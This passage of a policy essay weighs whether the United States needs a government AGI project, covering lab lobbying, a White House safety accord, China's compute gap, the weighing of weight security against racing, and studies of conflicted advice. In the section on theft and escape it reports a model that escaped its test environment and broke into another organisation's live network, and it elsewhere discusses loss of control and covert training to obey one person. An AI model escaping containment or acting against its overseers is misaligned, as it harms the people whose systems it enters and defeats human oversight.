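Their other recommendations are to find out which models companies use, share information on threats, punish Chinese developers that copy American models by harvesting the models' answers, and write lasting rules with allies. The measures already in force are weaker than these proposals. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American firms can sell it but doesn't stop anyone from downloading its weights. Three security agencies, including the FBI, issued a joint advisory in September 2026. In June, an executive order made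 it US policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries (Federal Register, 2026).

The administration has partly gone against what Anthropic wanted on chips. Anthropic had asked for tighter limits on sales to China, but Nvidia and AMD reportedly got permission to export chips there after agreeing to share the revenue with the government. Officials who depend on that income may find it harder to tighten these security rules later.

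### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Regulation can be worth as much to a company as a subsidy, and in 2026 the White House let the largest companies regulate themselves. In August it met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to discuss the review of frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) found that smaller labs were unhappy that the framework was unpublished. Companies that help draft a rule and can read it have an advantage over companies that have to guess what it says.

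On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but Trump called it morally binding. Trump's adviser David Sacks was satisfied that the companies were taking responsibility, while Amodei stressed that the accord was only a start.

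The accord came after a run of serious safety failures at AI companies. Mandatory rules could have delayed the signatories' products, so a voluntary accord is commercially valuable to them even though no money changes hands. The accord does mention possible future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for stricter rules.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026), his co-leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

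According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force is to coordinate federal policy and consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. Neither the force nor the accord came with announced funding. Because the force has no statutory authority, it would presumably have to use its members' staff and budgets. Clayton's group looks more like a committee than like the Manhattan Project, in which General Groves had a construction budget and many contractors.

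### What the companies asked for and what they got

| Request | Who asked | What followed | Money for the labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A funded AGI programme with multiyear contracts | The commission, 2024 | Separate agreements to use existing models | About $2 million obligated per lab in 2025 |
| Faster permits for data centres | OpenAI, 2024 | Order of July 2025 | None directly |
| Credit support for AI infrastructure | OpenAI, 2025 | Order allowing it, then a refusal of any bailout | No loan to a lab announced |
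| Secure data centres for classified work | Lehane, 2025 | Memorandum of June 2026 | No amount announced |
| Support for manufacturers and metals | Lehane, 2025 | Loans and share purchases | None directly |
| Tighter chip limits for China | Anthropic, 2025 | Some sales allowed for a share of revenue | None |
| Keeping unevaluated models out of federal agencies | OpenAI, 2026 | Advisory and proposals on Chinese models | None directly |

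The commission's proposal has had the least success. The government has agreements with most of the companies the proposal would have funded, but these are for using AI rather than racing to build AGI. The White House's summary of the June memorandum mentions neither multiyear contracting authority nor a DX rating.

The table doesn't show that companies got what they asked for because they asked. Some of the timing fits that explanation, since the July 2025 order came four months after Lehane's submission. But Lehane wrote in that submission that the administration had already proposed the financial measures he was endorsing, so the influence may have run the other way. DeepSeek's success had also alarmed officials that winter, giving them a reason to act regardless of any lab's lobbying.

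Lobbying budgets explain little of how the government treated OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies spent about the same on lobbying in 2025, and each received $1,999,998 from the Pentagon that summer. By March 2026, one had a new classified deal and the other had a label that could drive away customers, because they had given Hegseth different answers. Two companies are a very small sample, though, and lobbying may matter more for laws than for contracts. Early drafts of the July 2025 order would be better evidence. If the clause on loans and guarantees was in a draft written before OpenAI sent its submission on 13 March, the clause didn't originate with that submission.

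## Whether national security requires a government project

If the country needs a government AGI project to stay safe, it matters little that some of the project's advocates would make money from it. The security case has five premises:

1. The first state to build AGI gains a lasting advantage.
2. China is racing to build it.
3. American companies can't build it fast enough alone.
4. American companies can't protect it.
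5. A state project wouldn't make matters worse.

A state-owned project is justified only if most of these claims are true, but fewer could justify smaller measures. For example, if companies can't keep spies out, the government has a reason to help guard them even if China isn't racing.

### A lasting advantage

Aschenbrenner thought a lead of a few months might decide a war. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes what that would require. Superintelligence would have to increase military power very suddenly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or attack before it was complete. It would also have to stop a nuclear-armed enemy from retaliating. Otherwise China could still deter an American attack even if it fell far behind in AI.

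They chose to write about superintelligence because the case for a government project to build AGI is weaker. A country might gain more from spreading AGI through its economy than from building it first. The congressional commission, however, asked for a race to AGI.

The best argument for a sudden jump is still Aschenbrenner's claim that AI could speed up AI research. Suppose the United States is three months ahead and builds a system that makes research ten times faster. In the three months before China has an equivalent system, American labs make as much progress as they would have made in 30 months at the old pace. After that, both countries move equally fast. The United States is still three months ahead, but the gap in capability is ten times as large.

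Whether that gap would decide a war depends on how fast the leader can turn software into weapons. Tracking every enemy submarine would take a lot of sensors at sea, however clever the designers were. Breaking into computers mostly takes software, so a short lead could matter most there. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that a leading model can now carry out every stage of an attack on a real network by itself. Booz Allen is a government contractor, so it could gain work from its conclusion that the country must "create and sustain cyber overmatch".

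But leads in cyberattack don't last long. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 also built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security patches that hadn't reached users yet.

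The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949, but it didn't turn that monopoly into lasting control. The comparison isn't decisive, because AGI might be able to design better versions of itself, which an atomic bomb can't do. The premise that a lead in AGI would bring lasting control is plausible if superintelligence arrives suddenly, but weak if AGI spreads like most other technologies. For now, the most obvious use for a six-month lead in cybersecurity is to find and fix flaws in American software before attackers find them, which doesn't require a national AGI project.

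### What China is trying to do

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for AGI. They want to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. The 2017 national AI plan and the newer "AI Plus" initiative both have this purpose. Robots are a particular priority and a main target of a new $138 billion state venture capital fund.

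Some evidence does suggest that China is pursuing AGI. Chan notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving it, and he describes China's effort to make its own chips as "Manhattan Project-like". The latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to get around American export controls. A government that wanted AGI but couldn't buy the hardware would probably start by making chips. But a country that only wanted robots, phones and missiles would also have good reason to make its own, especially after the United States stopped selling it the best ones.

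Chinese companies are close behind American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, and Kimi's was only 64 days when Moonshot released its weights a month earlier.

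Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, and Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the American labs' lead over Chinese ones at six to nine months. None of these figures can include models that labs have kept secret.

China is much further behind in compute. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia.

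Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres. They counted the cooling units on its buildings to estimate how much power the computers could use, and then how many Huawei chips that power would support. They estimated that these chips would be equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, or 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. They expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus until at least 2028.

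China has added generating capacity so fast that electricity isn't what holds it back. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that China has over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, against 56 gigawatts in the United States. That is more than two-fifths of the US total, yet China has only about a seventh as much AI compute. Chan says the shortage is in advanced chip manufacturing, because Chinese factories can't buy the best chipmaking machines.

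Chan says Chinese labs have stayed close to American ones with so few chips by using more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing rented abroad and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, reports that Washington and the American labs moved against the last three in November. If Chinese progress depended mainly on those three, the gap should widen in 2027.

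One piece of evidence already counts against that. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) points out that Moonshot released K3.1 Pro after American labs had tightened their defences against distillation. Moonshot attributes the progress of the earlier K3 to its own design improvements. The company has an interest in saying so, but Chan also thinks distillation can't fully explain how good Chinese models are.

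Chinese companies are competing hard and are close behind American labs, but there is little evidence of a state crash programme to reach AGI first. The companies could still take the lead if American labs stopped, so the thin evidence isn't a good reason for the United States to stop alone, though it is a better reason not to spend as if a Chinese Manhattan Project already existed.

### The race against a German bomb

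The United States has misjudged a rival's project before. American scientists first pressed for an atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one. That fear was reasonable in 1939, because German chemists had discovered fission the year before and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, had stayed in Germany.

But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war, and gave up control of the research. A small effort to build a reactor continued, but it never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. That same year the US Army took over the American project and began to expand it enormously.

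The Allies didn't find good evidence that they had overestimated the German bomb project until November 1944, when an American intelligence mission called Alsos captured German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. By then the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford were largely built. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos soon afterwards, because he had joined to stop Hitler from having the only bomb. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bombs against Japan.

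It was reasonable for the scientists to act on a suspicion, because ignoring even a small chance that Hitler would get the bomb could have been disastrous. But an intelligence mission costs far less than a bomb programme, and in this case it came late. The project also continued after its original reason had gone, and an AGI project with hundreds of billions of dollars in contracts might be at least as hard to stop.

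The US government knows far more about Chinese AI than the Allies knew about German physics in 1942. Chinese labs publish their models, and satellites can photograph their data centres. China's leaders may still have secret plans, which is a reason to spend more on intelligence before spending on a race.

### How much public money would add

The four biggest cloud companies had capital spending of just over $200 billion in 2024, according to *Big tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (Goldman, 2026). By October 2026, Fortune reported, they planned to spend about $740 billion for the year. Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion.

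The whole wartime Manhattan Project cost between $28 billion and $37 billion in 2025 dollars. These four companies spend that much about every two to two and a half weeks. At its peak, the project took a share of national output that would be about $122 billion a year today, a sixth of what the companies plan to spend. Some of their money goes to warehouses and to data centres abroad, but half of it would still be three times the wartime share.

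If the government added $122 billion a year and companies didn't cut their own spending in response, total spending would rise by 16%. Companies' spending has almost doubled each year since 2024, so at that pace they would reach the same total on their own about three months later. If half of the public money replaced private money, the time gained would be about six weeks. If chip factories were already at full capacity, it could be close to zero.

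A three-month gain isn't trivial, because the current lead over Kimi is about that long. But it is a poor return on $122 billion a year, and the calculation assumes that the extra money buys more chips.

Berg and Ho estimated that a national project could put computing growth about two years ahead of trend. The gain would come mainly from pooling companies' chips, because the project's budget of $244 billion a year was close to what companies were already on course to spend. A single organisation with all the chips would have four to five times as much compute as the largest developer has alone.

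The government could order that without buying any chips, but every other lab and its customers would lose their computing power. The estimate also leaves out some delays. Researchers have to run smaller experiments before each big jump in scale, and a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips.

The United States may not need to pool its chips to stay ahead, even if China pools its own. Berg and Ho's figures imply that in 2025 the largest American developer had between a fifth and a quarter of the country's AI compute. If that is still roughly true, that company has 14–18% of the world's AI compute, compared with about 10% for all of China. The comparison is rough because Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, but it suggests that a Chinese Manhattan Project would start with less compute than a single American company.

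### Money, power and permits

Money isn't the bottleneck at present, but it could become one. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for growth to slow before 2030, along with tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy. If investors lost confidence while China kept building, the case for public funding would be stronger. The government could prepare for that without paying companies for data centres they already intend to build.

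Power is a more serious limit, though Berg and Ho think a national project could overcome it. They calculated the project would need 7.4 gigawatts in one place, more than New York City uses on average. Large power stations normally take about five years to build. But energy companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first. They estimated the power plants would cost about $8 billion, far less than the chips. They concluded that chips would run short before power did.

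An ordinary company can't requisition electricity or move ahead of other buyers waiting for a turbine, and it has to wait for permits and grid connections. Anthropic has warned that delays could push data centres abroad, which is a decent security argument for government help with permits and connections. But officials can issue permits faster without paying for a data centre or owning what is in it, and they have been doing so since July 2025.

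Companies may not be able to build fast enough under existing permitting rules, but that doesn't mean the country needs a government AGI project. It is a much better argument for changing the rules and expanding the grid than for having the government pay for compute.

### Theft, copying and escape

The claim that companies can't protect AGI covers three problems. Spies can steal the weights, competitors can train on a model's answers, and a model can break out of its test environment. Guarded buildings help mostly against the theft of weights.

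*America's Superintelligence Project* describes all the American frontier labs as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that agents of the Chinese Communist Party already have access to them. Outsiders can't easily check this, but it would be surprising if Chinese intelligence hadn't tried to gain access. How much a thief would gain depends on the size of the American lead. By Raschka's figures, stealing a released model today would save a Chinese lab roughly three months of work, and stealing an unreleased one could save more. If AI begins to speed up research, three months could be worth far more, and labs would need to improve their security before then.

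State control wouldn't guarantee secrecy. The Army protected the Manhattan Project with guards, fences and strict rules about who could know what, but Soviet agents still obtained key information from Los Alamos. Katzke and Futerman add that extreme security would be very expensive and might deter talented researchers. Concentrating the work in one place would also make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

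Distillation doesn't require a spy, because people can collect a model's answers through large networks of accounts. Chan describes such campaigns, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported. The labs have a commercial interest in these complaints, since the copies compete with their models. A secret state project would stop distillation of its own model by not selling it, but a private lab can also hold a model back. For models on sale, the remedies are checks on customers and sharing information between labs.

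According to Booz Allen, a model also escaped its test environment in July 2026, after discovering new software vulnerabilities, and broke into another organisation's live network. This became known as the Hugging Face incident, after the platform where developers share AI models. Physical barriers around the building wouldn't have stopped the model, because it got out over the network.

Isolating the test computers from the internet would be more useful, whether a company or the government owned them. The government could require isolation for dangerous tests and send inspectors to check. A secret laboratory might enforce isolation more strictly, but fewer outsiders would learn of its mistakes.

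The security premise is the strongest of the five. It justifies strict standards for storing model weights, outside testing, and help from counterintelligence agencies. The national security memorandum of June 2026 already directs agencies to help guard frontier models while companies keep them. Advocates of state ownership would need to show that companies couldn't protect their weights even with this help.

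### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the first two premises for the sake of argument and try to show that they make a race a bad idea. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand this and care above all about their own survival.

Under these assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. If it could steal the results, it would keep pace and the United States would gain little. If it couldn't, it would have a reason to attack before the project succeeded, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also warned. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways this might not happen. China might not understand what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely for one so large. Or China might think it could still win, which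 means a close race with no time to spare for safety.

If the United States avoided a war, it would still have to keep control of the system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is to lose control, but they argue that losing control of a system powerful enough to defeat every army would be a disaster. They also argue that building a system that powerful before anyone else would probably require very rapid progress. Safety methods that worked on one model might then fail on the next before anyone could replace them.

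The last danger is that winning a race meant to protect democracy could end democracy in the United States. The few people who controlled the system would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over China. They could more easily carry out a coup, and Congress and the public would have little chance to prevent one if the project had been built quickly and in secret.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does too. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

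Let p be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above one-ninth, or about 11%. This is why they think inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race.

The result depends heavily on the numbers. If being left behind meant conquest, it might be worth −100 instead of 0. A country that races might also lose, so suppose that when both race, each has an even chance of 2 or −100, which averages −49. Holding back is then better only if p is above about 86%. If racing alone were worth more than 10, each country would race even if it were certain that the other would not. The argument is strongest for people who think the winner would probably face war or lose control of its own system.

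Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is rational. The United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. Since the two outcomes would be equally disastrous for the American government, it goes ahead. If it thought there was only a 5% chance that China would build it, it would hold back. A mistake like the wartime one about Germany could therefore start a race that neither country wanted.

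### Whether the alternative to a race is realistic

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree on a moratorium. Anthony Aguirre, a co-author, co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a race could leave the United States without the hardware it needed to win.

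Any agreement would need a way to check who was keeping it. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because a project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. The Horinger study is a useful test, in which Cottier and Bye could tell which buildings had powerful computers and which were probably running. But their 90% range for the site's compute ran from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, a factor of almost four. Photographs also can't show what a computer is training.

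Telling a superintelligence project apart from civilian AI may be even harder, because companies now train their best commercial models, which are their main products, in the largest data centres. Katzke and Futerman wrote in 2024 that an effort to build superintelligence would look different from most civilian AI, but an inspector would have to distinguish a better coding assistant from a step towards superintelligence, and there might be no difference. Inspectors would probably need access to the data centres or monitoring built into the chips, which could reveal the secrets each side wanted to protect.

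The bigger problem with using *The Manhattan Trap* as a case against a state project is that it compares racing with mutual restraint. If Congress rejected a Manhattan Project, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would keep developing their models, and China could fear those almost as much as the government's. *The Manhattan Trap* is a good argument against racing to superintelligence, but it can't show whether a state project would be worse than what companies are already doing.

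### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, mainly concludes that nobody should be confident that centralising AGI development would be good. Its best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, mostly because it would put too much power in one place.

A single government project could either ease or intensify the race to build AGI. It would remove the competition between American labs that may lead them to neglect safety. But competing labs also examine each other's systems and try to look more responsible than their rivals, and a single project would remove those pressures too. Pooling chips might give the United States a longer lead over China, and so more time to slow down later. China could respond by pooling its own chips and trying harder to steal American model weights. Politicians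 who had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it difficult to pause.

By Raschka's figures, the three-month safety delay that Aschenbrenner had in mind would use up the entire current lead.

A single project could also either improve or weaken security. It would have fewer systems to protect and better access to government help, but it would be a more attractive target. If it grew very large, it might have more staff and buildings to guard than the separate labs did. Forethought thinks a single project is more likely to keep the model weights from criminals and small states than from China, which would have both the skill and a stronger motive to steal them.

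The effect of a single project on power is clearer. With several labs, customers can go elsewhere and rivals have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. A single project could keep its best system to itself. Someone inside could also more easily secretly train the system to obey one person, because fewer independent experts would be able to notice.

The note discusses safeguards for a centralised project, such as letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them. The law could also limit the project's ties to the rest of government, require it to publish what its systems can do, and forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Katzke and Futerman suggest building the AI to follow constitutional principles even against its operators' orders, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders.

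Forethought doubts that any such plan is strong enough, because a government could drop its own safeguards once the project was powerful, whereas competing labs have to sell good products to survive. This objection is fair, but it also weakens Forethought's preferred alternative, in which it expects regulation to control the worst effects of competition between private labs. Governments can abandon regulation too, and so far the White House has relied on a voluntary accord for frontier labs' safety.

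A centralised project could be an improvement if labs kept competing recklessly and Congress refused to regulate them, especially if the project aimed at safety and China wasn't close behind. But a secret project set up to win a race has most of the disadvantages that Forethought describes and few of the benefits.

### Which measures the evidence supports

| Measure | Security reason | Support | Commercial effect |
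|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding model weights | Spies can save a rival months of work | Strong | Labs gain if the state pays, but strict rules cost them money |
| Outside tests and isolation rules | A model has already escaped a test | Strong | Labs face costs and delays |
| Intelligence on Chinese AI | Beijing's aims are uncertain | Strong | Small |
| Export controls on chips and chipmaking machines | China is short of advanced chips | Fairly strong for now | American labs gain, Nvidia loses sales |
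| Faster permits and a larger grid | Power could delay data centres | Moderate | Data-centre owners and suppliers gain |
| Public money for compute | Companies might build too slowly | Weak while private spending is high | Labs and chipmakers gain |
| Government ownership of AGI | All five premises | Weak at present | Labs lose their main product |

Chan thinks export controls have slowed Chinese AI for now but, like Nvidia's Jensen Huang, he also thinks they have spurred China's chip industry, a drawback missing from the table. The controls are more valuable if AGI arrives within a few years than if it takes 20, so someone who expects AGI by 2028 should favour strict ones. Anthropic, which wants strict controls, has been consistent on this point.

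The measures with the strongest security case would mostly cost frontier labs money or earn them little. Public funding for compute has one of the weakest security cases, though it could be worth tens of billions of dollars to a lab. A company that cites China when it asks for subsidies should have to explain why private investors won't pay and what security the public would get in return.

New evidence could strengthen the case for government ownership. Intelligence agencies might find that China was moving most of its AI chips into one secret project, or a lab might have its model weights stolen despite meeting strict government security standards. AI might also speed up research so much that a few months' lead threatened nuclear deterrence. This would make a state project more tempting but also more likely to be attacked, so the government would have to weigh ownership against an agreement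 with China.

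## What research on interested advice shows

Much of the evidence that could strengthen the case for a government AGI project would come from AI labs, which might profit from the project, or from intelligence agencies, which rarely publish their sources. Outsiders would have to decide how much to trust them. Researchers have studied how financial interests affect advice in medicine, economics and laboratory games, and a few have looked at how AI companies influence policy. None of these studies measures how much such interests distort forecasts about AGI, so the figures from other fields are a rough guide at best.

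### Why "he profits, so he is wrong" fails

Someone who would gain from a claim can still be right about it. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for judging a claim by its source instead of the evidence for it. Lehane's figure of 429 gigawatts of new Chinese generating capacity would be just as accurate if someone with no financial interest had published it, and anyone can compare it with Chinese energy statistics. Readers can also judge the reasoning for themselves when the figure is used to justify a tax credit for data centres.

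An adviser's interest matters when the audience has to take something on trust. Outsiders can't check what a lab reports about a model it hasn't released. A forecast that superintelligence will arrive in 2028 is a judgement, and a forecaster can make it in good faith while giving too much weight to evidence that suits him. Even an adviser who states only checkable facts has chosen which ones to mention. In 2024, the congressional commission asked its audience to take a lot on trust, because it published no evidence that China was racing to build AGI.

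### How far a reader should move

Suppose a reader thinks a claim, for example that China has a secret AGI project, is as likely to be true as false. An adviser without a stake would make the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. An adviser with a stake would make it 90% of the time if true and 60% if false. These percentages are invented.

If there are 200 such claims and half are true, the adviser without a stake asserts 80 of the true ones and 20 of the false ones. Since 80 of his 100 assertions are true, the reader's confidence in a claim he asserts should rise from 50% to 80%. The adviser with a stake asserts 90 true claims and 60 false ones. Only 90 of his 150 assertions are true, so the reader's confidence should rise to 60%.

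If an adviser makes a claim with probability *a* when it is true and *b* when it is false, a reader who started at even odds should, after hearing it, believe it with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the adviser is equally likely to make the claim either way, the reader should stay at 50%. The reader should drop below 50% only if the adviser makes the claim more often when it is false than when it is true. Anyone who concludes that a claim is wrong because the adviser profits from it is assuming this, but very few financial interests have that effect.

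The adviser with a stake is more informative when he declines to make the claim than when he makes it. He stays silent about 10 of the true claims and 40 of the false ones, so his silence should lower the reader's confidence in the claim to 20%, as the other adviser's silence would. A chipmaker that said the country had enough chips would therefore deserve serious attention.

Several interested advisers together can also provide good evidence. If four made the claim independently, the reader's confidence in it should rise to about 84%. But advisers who copy each other count as only one source, as when the trade association repeated Lehane's figure of 429 gigawatts to the Senate.

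### What drug trials show

Medicine has the best statistics, because researchers disclose who paid for most clinical trials. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

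The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard quality checks, and they were better at blinding (hiding from patients or doctors who gets which treatment). But their conclusions matched their own results less often. Lundh and colleagues inferred an industry bias that the standard checks don't detect. A company can, for example, compare its drug with a weak rival. Part of the difference may not come from bias, since companies have reason to pay for large trials of the drugs that look most promising. The reviewers rated the evidence on conclusions as low quality, so the 1.34 is only approximate.

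The pattern persists in newer trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those that also had other funders.

The link between industry funding and favourable results seems to depend very heavily on the type of study. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, combined reviews from medical journals. Among observational studies, in which researchers analyse what happened without assigning treatments, the odds of a significant result in the sponsor's favour were 22.4 times higher with industry money. The difference was much smaller among randomised trials. Researchers have more choices to make in observational studies, so they have more room to make choices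 that favour the sponsor.

Forecasts of AGI leave even more room for bias, because nobody can run a randomised trial of a Manhattan Project. The ratio of 1.34 may therefore understate how much an interest can skew a forecast, but no set of comparable AGI forecasts exists for calculating a better number.

Governments have interests too. Barrios and colleagues cite one study in which government-funded economists reported larger benefits from public spending, and another in which central bank staff reported larger effects from their own banks' bond-buying. Officials who hope to run an AGI project deserve the same scrutiny as companies that hope to supply it.

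Barrios and colleagues also asked economists and members of the American public how much they trusted short descriptions of research findings, before and after learning of a conflict of interest. Trust fell by 28% on average. The size of the payment made little difference, with trust falling by 37% for a $10,000 consulting fee and by 44% for $1 million. From these answers, they estimated that a paper with a conflict changes a reader's mind 39% less than it would without one.

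The invented adviser lost more influence than that, because his stake cut the reader's shift by two-thirds, from 30 percentage points to 10. In the survey's closest real case, readers discounted research by 58% when it used private data whose owner could review the results. A lab that publishes tests of its own unreleased model is in a similar position. But the survey measured how readers react, and readers may be too suspicious or not suspicious enough.

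### When advisers disclose their interest

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it, as Kuiken did when he listed his Anthropic seat in his official biography. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this remedy by asking students to guess the value of coins in a jar. Cain gives the details in a dissertation of the same name.

The 147 students played either advisers, who could examine each jar closely, or estimators, who saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high.

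| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates, disclosed | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the advice about $4 higher. Estimators who knew about the conflict moved only about $2.50 further from the advice than those who didn't know, and they earned about a fifth less. Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the audience to discount what they say, or because they feel free to do so after giving fair warning.

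The coin experiment was flawed because students tended to undervalue the jars, which held $18.16 on average, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them towards the truth. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people and four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000. Those paid for high estimates suggested $236,000 when this incentive was not disclosed and $255,000 when it was.

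In 2019, Sunita Sah published a replication of the main house-price study in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosing their conflict of interest, but Sah found little or no sign that disclosure made the estimates of the people they advised higher or less accurate. When she combined the two studies, advice recipients still ended up with less money after disclosure. The evidence for an effect on advisers is therefore stronger than for an effect on recipients.

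Other experiments found that disclosure reduced bias when audiences could punish bad advice, or when advisers had reputations to protect. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. They argue that most real-life bias is unintentional and hard to prove. This is a good reply, though Cain was defending his own earlier results, which gave him some interest in the conclusion. Barrios and colleagues estimate that readers discount a paper by only 13% when its author has a record of publishing similar findings.

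AGI policy resembles Cain's games in that advisers run little risk of exposure, because nobody may know for years whether a forecast was honest. But each player in those games had one anonymous adviser, whereas Congress hears from rival companies, academics and campaigners. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Competition should help on chip exports, where Anthropic and Nvidia contradict each other, but it helps much less on electricity, which every lab wants more of.

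*The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, found in six experiments that disclosing a conflict of interest could reduce people's trust in advice yet increase the pressure to follow it, because they felt obliged to help the adviser. A congressional aide getting advice face to face at a private dinner might feel that pressure, but someone reading a policy paper at home probably wouldn't.

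Large numbers can also influence people who have been warned about them. Cain describes a mock trial in which jurors heard that a lawyer's request for damages wasn't evidence. When the lawyer asked for $15 million to $50 million, the median award was $15 million, and when he asked for $50 million to $150 million, it was $50 million. A proposal to spend trillions on AGI could similarly make a subsidy of $50 billion seem modest, even to people who reject the proposal.

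### Studies of AI companies' influence

Critics often describe AI policy as regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, critics who call a Manhattan Project for AGI "capture" have to show that it would harm the public as well as that companies influenced it, so they still have to answer the national security argument for it.

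Wei and colleagues interviewed policy experts in early 2024, before Aschenbrenner's essay or the commission's report came out. Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials discuss, as an important channel for companies. One example was the claim that regulation would make America lose an "AI arms race" with China. Yet most of the experts didn't think companies had captured American AI policy. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI, so the sample probably wasn't biased in the industry's favour.

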